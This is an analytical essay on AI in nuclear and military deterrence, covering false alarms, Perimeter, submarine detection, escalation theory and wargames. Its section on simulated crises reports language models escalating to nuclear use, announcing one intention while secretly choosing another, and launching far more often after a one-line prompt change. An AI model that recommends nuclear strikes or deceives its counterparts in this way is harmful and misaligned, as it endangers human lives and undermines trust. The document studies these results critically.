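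The officers in 1979 and 1980 could bypass the faulty equipment and check the sensors directly. Petrov had less to check and relied mainly on his idea of what an American attack would look like. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have judged the apparent attack in 1979 to be real. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in an attack, so only someone who could look beyond that data could recognise it as a tape.

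Lin's argument depends on where the tape entered the system. In 1979 the stations had nothing to report. Software connected directly to them, rather than through NORAD's computer, could have detected the mismatch as the officers did. Designers should therefore keep at least one source of information that does not pass through the same computer as the others. An AI system that merges every source into one assessment could remove that check, especially if the staff who used to call the stations lose their jobs.

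### How much an alarm should worry anyone

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects every real attack, but it also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. Only about 1% of its alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

In general, if p is the daily chance of an attack and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is p / (p + f(1 − p)), assuming perfect detection. The system in the example is 99.99% accurate, giving the right answer on 9,999 days out of 10,000. But when an event is rare enough, false alarms far outnumber real ones even if the false-alarm rate is low, which is known as the base-rate problem. Better detection can't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect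 detection. An alarm would be as likely to be real as false only if the system raised just one false alarm in about 2,700 years.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack on a particular day rises to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same machine is real about 91% of the time. An officer would then have good reason to believe it, but a country that launched in response would still start a nuclear war by mistake one time in eleven. False alarms may also become more frequent, because both sides move forces around and hold exercises.

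A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent. Suppose a radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. The two together then raise a false alarm on one day in ten million, and in the calm case an alarm from both is real 91% of the time, compared with 1% for the satellites alone. If one fault can affect both readings, as the training tape could, the second reading adds almost nothing.

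The rates in these examples are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The two countries had the four false alarms described above in under four years, or roughly one per 700 days of operation, counting each country's system separately. That overstates the long-run rate, because the period starts and ends with an alarm, but it suggests that the equipment of the time gave false alarms more often than the one in 10,000 assumed here. The chance of an attack is even harder to estimate, because the record contains no attacks.

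### No real attacks to learn from

Machine learning has plenty of examples for some warning tasks. Countries have launched thousands of test missiles and space rockets, and a model could learn from these what a launch looks like in satellite data. This might have prevented the false alarm that clouds triggered in Oko. But to recognise an attack, a model would have to identify a pattern of many launches by an enemy who has thought about how to confuse the defender. As Horowitz points out, any algorithm for this would have to train on simulated data.

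A model trained on simulations learns what the people who wrote them expected an attack to look like, so it could miss one they hadn't imagined. It could also be very confident that the 1979 training tape showed a real attack, because the tape would look like the attacks in its training data.

Testing is hard for the same reason. To be 95% confident that a system raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could test it on old recordings instead, but replaying 40 years of recordings without a false alarm would only show that the rate is probably below one day in about 4,900. This estimate also assumes that the next 40 years will resemble the last 40, and every significant update to the model would require a new test.

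Software could still improve warning. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch faster would give leaders more time to think and could make a hasty response to a false alarm less likely. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take ten to fifteen minutes, so two extra minutes would matter. The extra time reduces the danger if leaders use it to wait for radar to confirm the attack. The gain is smaller if they still launch before the enemy's missiles land, and confidence in the software could then make the danger greater.

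Lin stresses that the danger also depends on the weapons. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a government may want to launch them on warning, before incoming warheads destroy them. A country without silo missiles would not need to act on an alarm until something exploded. Getting rid of silos would reduce the harm from a false alarm whether a chip, a satellite or a neural network caused it.

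Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. Mistakes should have small consequences, and companies should already be doing something similar. People should have time to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it was right. It should also be possible to turn off the AI without stopping everything else, and to limit the damage if it fails. Predicting which missile parts will soon need replacing largely meets these conditions, but judging whether an attack has begun meets almost none of them.

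Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The United States continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons remain reliable, looking for signs such as debt, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sort this information and flag cases for a person to review, or help confirm someone's identity at a storage site by the way they walk. A false alarm in the identity check would inconvenience only the person being checked.

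### Retaliation when the leaders may be dead

Warning systems advise people before a decision. The Soviet Union also built a system, called Perimeter, for use if the people who were supposed to decide were dead. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation.

Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack, then notify the General Staff and wait for an answer. If none came, it would transfer the authority to launch to local commanders and fire communication rockets that carried the order across the country. Horowitz adds that people disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

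Accounts of Perimeter disagree mainly about how much it left to people. Some early Western descriptions made it sound like a doomsday machine that could launch everything by itself. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes a Soviet plan for full automation that the leadership considered and rejected. In the version the Soviets built, someone in authority had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors detected an attack and contact with the General Staff was lost, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch the rockets.

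If Hoffman is right, Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of an order, but not the decision between them. The American system for sending launch orders also worked automatically once a person had activated it. But the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have known almost nothing except that their instruments indicated explosions and that nobody was answering. They would have been in the loop, but like the reviewer who has twenty seconds to check a target, they would have had little basis for their decision.

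Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war by mistake less likely. A leader facing a doubtful alarm could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the alarm turned out to be real. In the base-rate example, this amounts to replacing satellite warnings with a trigger that has a much lower rate of false alarms, because it depends on ground shaking, which sunlight on clouds cannot cause. This is a good argument for delaying retaliation but a weaker one for automating it, since a country whose submarines can survive an attack can also wait. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack on the leadership.

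In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon, a Russian uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform. He notes that it could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, and that people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In October 2025 Putin said Russia had tested it with its reactor running.

Radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so Russia's Poseidon torpedo would have to navigate mostly by itself. If it left port only after a person had ordered an attack on a particular city, its autonomy would resemble a cruise missile's. A Poseidon that waited off New York in peacetime would be far more dangerous, because it would have no crew to deal with a fault or question a garbled order. Public information about the weapon doesn't show which of these uses Russia intends.

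North Korea has made the most explicit written commitment to automatic nuclear use. A law it passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces and requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers their command and control. "Automatically" could refer to a machine, but it could also mean that officers hold sealed orders to fire if Kim dies, which strategists call pre-delegation. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built an automatic launcher. The law may be intended mainly as a warning to South Korea, which has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war.

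### Finding submarines and mobile missiles, and hiding them

AI could affect nuclear forces without entering their command systems, by helping an enemy find the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that a country keeps for a second strike. Drones could watch for the trucks over long periods while software combined their video with satellite images and intercepted signals. Horowitz writes that an enemy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Algorithms could also suggest where to search, and the US Navy's research office has collected ocean data to train software that would track submarines better than people do.

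A country that feared losing its weapons in this way might feel pressure to use them first in a crisis. Lin gives the same warning about submarines.

But finding most of the weapons is not enough to prevent retaliation. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missiles and its enemy has an independent 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. The enemy would destroy all 50 only about 8% of the time. At 99% per missile, it would destroy them all about 60% of the time, leaving a 40% chance that at least one survives and could destroy a city. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one flaw in the enemy's software could hide a dozen missiles, or one stolen codebook could expose them all.

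Trucks also move, and Horowitz points out that an attacker has to track all of them across a large country, send their positions to its own weapons, and strike before they leave. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Sensors and software have improved enormously since then, but an attacker still has to find nearly all the launchers at the same moment.

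Submarines are probably safer still. An underwater drone that follows one must be quiet, carry enough power to keep up, and report the submarine's position through water that blocks most radio. Horowitz thinks this would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI, and acknowledges that the risk would grow if these advances came faster than most experts expect.

The side that is hiding can use AI too. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that the technology may help deception at least as much as detection. Software could plan a truck's route around satellite passes, or design decoys that fool an image model. If a country sends out 450 decoys with its 50 real missiles, and the enemy's software recognises 95% of the missiles but mistakes 10% of the decoys for missiles, it will report about 92 targets, nearly half of them fake. Even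 if the enemy attacked all 92, it would miss two or three real missiles.

It is hard to say whether the hider or the attacker will gain more from AI. The hider can test its decoys only against its own software, and may not learn that the enemy has seen through them. The attacker cannot be sure that it has seen through them either, and a mistake would do it far more harm. So the bigger danger may be that a government wrongly believes the enemy can find its weapons, since fear of losing them could push it to act.

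### Do secure arsenals make states more careful with AI?

Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more risk it will take with AI. A government that is sure its submarines would survive has little to gain from automating its warning or retaliation, and a lot to lose from an accident. A government that fears one strike could disarm it, or kill everyone who could order a response, may prefer an unreliable machine to no retaliation at all. He expects countries such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States.

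A state's confidence in its nuclear forces seems to affect whether it keeps humans in control more than its number of warheads does. In 2016, while the U.S. Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Britain and France have small arsenals, and each can usually count on only one missile submarine at sea, but both trust those submarines and have promised to keep humans in control.

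Russia's automation is harder to explain by doubts about its second strike. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals, with missile submarines and hundreds of mobile missiles, yet it has Perimeter and Poseidon, and its officials have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz argues that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and so depends more on nuclear weapons early in a war, but that is a different reason from doubting its second strike. Poseidon fits the second-strike theory better, because Putin presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which could stop Russia's retaliation. Perimeter also fits if Moscow doubted that its leaders, rather than its missiles, would survive an attack.

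The argument therefore explains Russia only if low "second-strike confidence" is defined broadly enough to include doubts about missiles, leaders, communications or enemy defences. Any government has at least one of these worries. Testing the theory would require measuring a state's confidence from evidence other than its interest in automation, such as how often it sends submarines to sea or disperses its mobile missiles.

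North Korea fits more easily because it has a small arsenal, a leader whom its enemies have planned to kill, and a law promising automatic retaliation. The law is evidence of an interest in automatic retaliation, but not of any use of AI. Kim may also not want a machine or an officer to be able to launch without him. But Horowitz suggests that autocrats might come to like AI because it would let them rely on fewer soldiers who might turn against them.

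If Horowitz is right, a country that gets better at hunting submarines could make itself less safe, because its rival would lose confidence in its own submarines and might automate more of its warning and launch systems. He accepts that the evidence so far is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim. Governments rarely publish how their nuclear command systems work.

### Language models in simulated crises

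Staff officers could ask a language model to summarise a crisis or compare options, so researchers have begun to test what the models recommend. No government has proposed letting a language model launch nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first well-known test. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, five models took part in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. Escalation was often sudden and unpredictable, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. Those models are now long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

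In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against a copy of itself. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a wider nuclear campaign, but a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more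 extreme one turned both into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

Deadlines seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline, and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different crisis scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

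Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not hold the models back. Another possible explanation for their escalation is the rules of the game. The side that escalated higher gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a nuclear attack on conventional forces gained it more. A side won the game once its lead in territory was large enough. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win therefore had good reason to escalate and no reason to concede. People might have behaved much the same under those rules, but Payne did not run the game with human players.

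*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models an explicit incentive to launch. Each advised a country that could win immediately by launching against an enemy with no nuclear weapons. The instructions did not mention civilians but said that the leadership expected to win. In the version where the country was already far ahead and didn't need to launch, GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in all 30 English-language runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched.

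Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs of that version but in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English, the model's launch rate rose to 93%. The same instruction with "Japanese" gave 37%, although the rest of the prompt was still in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of the atomic bombings. That may be so, but the rise from 40% to 93% is just as striking, since the added instruction was not about nuclear weapons.

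The largest test found much lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched almost every time in Touchent's study, used nuclear weapons in Payne's games mostly when it faced a deadline, and hardly ever chose them in the study by Jensen and colleagues. So a figure like 95% describes how a model behaved in a particular game, and we can't read it as the chance that the model would recommend a nuclear strike to a general.

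The models' inconsistency is itself a reason for caution. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try could give the opposite advice. But consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

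How often the models chose a nuclear threat or strike also depended on the country they advised, averaging 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models' answers often mentioned them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* summarises earlier work that found models most aggressive when they played the United States, although that work was not specifically about nuclear weapons.

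None of these studies tested what people do with the advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting an ally or asking for more information. A better experiment would give the same crisis to two groups of officers, one with a language model and one without, and compare what they decide and what they check. It would also use models that companies have set up for military staff with added instructions and documents, because these could change the answers as much as Touchent's one sentence did.

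### What the promises of human control cover

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The wording of these promises varies. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that they would keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

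Lin objects that such promises leave the most likely uses of AI undefined. They clearly cover the order to launch, but it is much less clear whether they cover assessing a warning or advising on which targets to strike. He imagines a fully automated process that begins with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to a president. The president would still make the decision, so the process would satisfy a promise of human control. But the president would know only what the system had reported, and might accept it too readily because of automation bias.

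Lin's objection applies fully to the statement by Biden and Xi, which mentions only the decision. It applies less to the 2022 paper, because "informing" a decision would normally include telling a president that missiles are on the way. But the three governments can still decide for themselves which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean one officer watching a screen.

In late 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to go further. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. The three Western powers may have done so without abandoning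 their 2022 promise, since the resolution covered whole systems and not just critical actions. It also described human control as a measure to keep until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, and none of the three plans to eliminate its own soon.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

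Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they at least make governments discuss what the humans are for. The false alarms suggest a more specific commitment. A government could promise that before any warning of an attack reaches its leader, a person will check the warning against the original sensor data without using the software that raised the alarm. It could also promise to tell the leader how often that kind of alarm has been wrong.

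## Does nuclear deterrence theory apply to AI-enabled forces?

Nuclear deterrence theory partly applies to AI-enabled forces. Nuclear strategists explained how mutual fear can push two countries into a war that neither wants, and this reasoning applies to drones as well as missiles. Their account of how the threat of retaliation prevents war applies much less well, because it depends on properties of nuclear weapons that drones and military software mostly lack.

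### What nuclear deterrence depends on

A nuclear-armed country can deter an attack because it can do more harm than any government would accept, its enemies know this, and they could not remove that ability by striking first. The rarity of nuclear use also helps, because any use would be an unmistakable break with the past.

Drones have not done harm on that scale. Russia has sent thousands of drones against Ukraine's cities, and drones cause most of Russia's casualties, yet both countries have kept fighting. Both governments can evidently bear this kind of harm, and they can bear losing drones even more easily.

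An enemy also can't easily see how good an AI-enabled force is. A country can parade a thousand drones, but their value in a war depends on whether the software recognises a tank under netting or copes with a new kind of jamming. Demonstrating these abilities would help the enemy design better decoys and jammers. Nuclear tests didn't have this drawback, because knowing that a bomb worked didn't help anyone survive it. Governments therefore have good reason to hide their best software, even though it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

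Drones are better suited to retaliation, because an army can scatter them among warehouses and trucks, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them all. But to deter an attack, the surviving weapons also have to be frightening. The missiles on one surviving submarine could destroy several cities, while a few thousand surviving drones would bring more of the kind of strikes that Ukraine and Russia have endured for years.

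Armies also use drones every day, so each side has a realistic idea of what the other's older models can do. But daily use blurs the line between use and non-use that makes any nuclear use so alarming. If a hundred drones crossed the border last night and a hundred and twenty cross tonight, the defender has no reason to think anything important has changed.

AI-enabled forces can still deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) says that the United States is developing fleets of cheap drones that could create a "hellscape" for a Chinese force invading Taiwan. To be deterred, Chinese leaders would only have to believe that too few of their ships would reach Taiwan for the invasion to succeed. Minefields and fortresses deter attacks in the same way, so explaining this kind of deterrence does not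 require nuclear theory.

### The fear of surprise attack

In the late 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Suppose peace is worth P to a country, striking first is worth F, and suffering the first strike is worth S. If the country believes there is a probability q that its rival is about to attack, waiting is worth qS + (1 − q)P on average. Striking first is worth F whatever the rival intended. Striking first therefore pays when F is greater than qS + (1 − q)P, which rearranges to:

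q > (P − F) / (P − S)

If peace (P) is worth 0, striking first (F) −40 and being struck first (S) −100, then striking first is terrible but better than waiting for an attack that is certain to come. A country should wait if it thinks the chance of an attack is below a threshold of 40%. If faster weapons let the attacker destroy most of the enemy's forces before they can respond, F might rise to −10, which would lower the threshold to 10%.

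The table shows this change and two others, with P at 0 throughout.

| Situation | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| Faster weapons favour the attacker | −10 | −100 | 10% |
| The victim is sure to retaliate | −95 | −100 | 95% |
| Both sides risk mainly machines | −5 | −10 | 50% |

When an adversary has a secure second-strike capability, such as missile submarines, striking first is almost as bad as being struck, so even a badly frightened government has reason to wait.

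Multiplying all the values by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. Two sides with drone fleets can therefore be as tempted to shoot first as two sides with nuclear forces, even though a mistake would do far less damage. This is the part of nuclear theory that applies best to AI-enabled forces.

The formula also shows where the theory applies less well. If a government thinks it would gain from an attack (F is greater than P), it will strike even if it is sure its rival is peaceful. The threat of nuclear retaliation prevents this by making F dreadful for everyone, but a threat to send more drones may not be enough to deter an attack.

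Low thresholds are dangerous partly because one country's fear of attack can increase the other's. Suppose each country will strike first if it puts the chance of an attack by the other above 10%, and both currently put it at 6%. A faulty sensor raises one country's estimate to 9%, so it puts its forces on alert. Its rival sees the alert, realises that the first country is close to striking, and raises its own estimate to 12%, which is high enough for it to attack. With thresholds of 40%, the two governments would probably have responded to the same fault by calling each other instead of attacking.

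Governments do not calculate like this, and nobody knows the true values. A government that expects to lose its position slowly in peacetime might put P at −30 rather than zero. With F at −40 and S at −100, its threshold would fall from 40% to about 14%.

### Escalation at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two forces have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. A swarm that waits for a person's permission may not survive the first attack, so each side lets its software respond within a split second. A glint of sunlight or a sudden turn by the other side could then start the shooting. Neither side could rule this out by testing, because neither has the other's software.

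Civilian software has already behaved like this. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs, each following its owner's instructions, drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program kept its price just below its competitor's, while the other stayed about 27% above the first. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book to $23 million in roughly 52 rounds.

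Altmann and Sauer also cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices collapsed. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered most of it in under an hour. Automatic pauses in trading helped stop the fall. No authority can impose a pause on two navies the way a stock exchange can on all its traders. Each navy could still limit its own swarm, for example by letting it fire back once and then making it wait for permission.

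The analogy between rising prices and escalating drone swarms is limited, because a price can rise indefinitely, while a swarm runs out of drones and can only hit targets within reach. Two swarms could turn a standoff into a battle before anyone understood what was happening, but they could not launch nuclear missiles that remained under separate human control, so people would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons.

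Fast fighting could push governments towards using nuclear weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a government afraid of losing quickly might turn to them sooner. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment gave Keating the example of a war over Taiwan in which the United States used AI so much better than China did that China faced a rapid defeat. Horowitz adds that fear of such a defeat could lead governments to let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to plan to launch on warning of an attack.

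But Horowitz also points out that nuclear-armed states already plan for setbacks in a conventional war, so a quick defeat would not be a new problem for them. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. And although autonomy can shorten the time leaders have to decide, it can also lengthen it, since more resilient communications would make a government less afraid of losing contact with its forces.

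A conventional attack could also look like the start of a nuclear one. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes a scenario set around 2030 in which NATO uses swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad while trying to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks as these targets, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still could.

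The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of this argument. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir that detects incoming nuclear missiles, and the Spiderweb drones later hit nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear that a disarming strike would follow, and it might react differently to an American drone swarm.

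Laird also worries that software could misread restraint. A commander who halts an advance for a day may be making room for diplomacy, but an autonomous force programmed to exploit every opening might treat the pause as weakness and attack. Human officers misread such signals too, but they can at least consider whether the pause is a signal.

Automation might also be useful as a threat. Keating describes a 2019 paper in which Horowitz reimagined the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In this version, President Kennedy blockades the island with ships programmed to fire on any vessel that tries to cross the line. Soviet leaders might doubt that Kennedy would order an attack, but the ships would fire without his order. He would have given up his ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. He would also depend on the ships' programming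 to distinguish a deliberate crossing from a vessel that had drifted off course.

The threat also works only if the other side believes it. A driver can see that the other car has no steering wheel, but a captain cannot see whether the ship ahead is in automatic mode. Its government could claim that it is, but would have good reason to do so even if the claim were untrue.

### The RAND wargame and later evidence

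*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to explore these problems. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

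In this game, the speed of the autonomous systems caused escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, much as in Horowitz's version of the blockade. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

RAND calls the report exploratory, which seems right. The result came from a single game. The same players did not go through the same crisis without autonomous systems, so nobody can say how much of the escalation the machines caused. The people who design and run such a game also have to decide how imaginary machines behave. The game is better evidence about how people might use autonomy, for example to send signals.

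A more recent game at the Hoover Institution gave a different picture of those choices. Keating played it in late 2025 with a bipartisan group of congressional staff and China specialists, who acted as senior Chinese officials in a standoff near Taiwan. The commander of a Chinese naval force asked permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defence of all the ships. The system had never been used in combat and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's group switched it on but required a person to approve each shot.

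The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members, and the crisis came close to all-out war. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a person in the loop, however bad the crisis became. This suggests that people may be more cautious than Altmann and Sauer feared, although the players didn't risk losing a real ship by waiting.

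Simulations with language models suggest the opposite. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. Deterrence theory usually treats credibility as a good thing, but Schelling's model suggests how it could backfire, because a credible threat also raises the other side's estimate of q. However, the game rewarded escalation with territory, which may explain the result just as well. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* warns that such abstract games offer only limited insight into real escalation.

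A randomised experiment would be more convincing. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run this way in early 2023, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. Researchers could vary the autonomy of the players' own weapons in the same way and compare how often the crises turned into wars.

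The closest real case may be the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Keating says it was probably the first in which two nuclear-armed rivals both used AI-augmented weapons and AI-generated misinformation. The misinformation made it hard to tell what was happening and pushed both countries towards more aggressive positions, but they agreed to a ceasefire after four days. One conflict can't settle whether deterrence theory applies to AI-enabled forces, especially since most of the weapons were probably under close human control.

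### When only machines are lost

Autonomous weapons could also make it easier to avoid a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people. He also said it would have made a big difference if the drone had carried an American. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States again did not retaliate with force.

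Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar pattern in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), which used wargames with national security professionals to compare drones with crewed aircraft. Players tended to respond less harshly to the loss of a drone. In Schelling's terms, a country loses less by being struck first if the strike destroys only machines, so it can wait and find out what happened.

But players in those games were also more willing to send drones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that this willingness matters more. Soldiers' deaths hurt a government politically, so one that can send machines instead will start more small conflicts, and some of those will grow. The problem would get worse as the weapons improved, even if they killed no additional civilians. They also expect weaker countries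 that cannot kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism or assassination, which would put people back in danger.

Suppose two rivals using crewed forces have ten military incidents in a decade, each with a 5% chance of becoming a war. That gives an average of 0.5 wars per decade. If replacing crews with machines cut the chance to 2% but the rivals had 30 incidents, the average would rise to 0.6, even though each incident would be safer. With 20 incidents, it would fall to 0.4. Researchers would need to know how machines change both the risk per incident and the number of incidents, and there is little evidence on how much more often countries would start them.

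The restraint may also end as soon as somebody dies. Before their game, RAND's researchers wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but Wong recalled that the first human deaths made it "a different game".

RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An ally's soldiers near a border signal commitment because an invader would have to kill them, and their government would find it hard to do nothing. A government could more easily accept the loss of a hundred drones. Yet the game also suggested that other countries might not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. These two findings have opposite implications for deterrence, and one exploratory game cannot show which matters more.

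### Is it an arms race?

The scholars Hatz reviewed mostly reject "arms race" as a label for AI as a whole. To explain why, she cites Matthijs Maas, who argued in 2019 that AI is not a specific weapon. If Chinese hospitals use AI to diagnose cancer earlier, the United States is no less safe and American hospitals may be able to copy the method, whereas a new Chinese missile offers Americans no comparable benefit.

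Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, raised a different objection in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, noting that AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He prefers the term "adoption competition", meaning a contest over which military can change its habits enough to use the technology well.

Scharre is probably right about what decides the competition, but the budget share is a weak argument about the label. Software can be cheap and still change how every expensive weapon works. The share also depends on what counts as AI spending. The Pentagon's 2027 request of about $54 billion for its drone group would be well over 1% of the defence budget, though much of that money would buy airframes and engines rather than AI.

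Altmann and Sauer quote a better test, a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Under this definition, a deployment is destabilising if it leads the other side to deploy something in response, which then leads the first side to deploy still more.

Some military AI meets this test. Ukraine built Delta, and Russia hurried to build an equivalent. Jammers led to drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, which in turn give the enemy a reason to develop other defences. In 2020 Laird expected Russia to concentrate on nuclear and hypersonic weapons and not to compete much in autonomous ones. But the war in Ukraine led Russia to build enormous numbers of drones because it needed them at the front, not because it was trying to match the Pentagon.

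Governments may also race to give machines more decisions. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except where events moved faster than people could react. But he accepted that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. Such a race would be hard to see, because a country can allow its weapons more autonomy without buying new ones.

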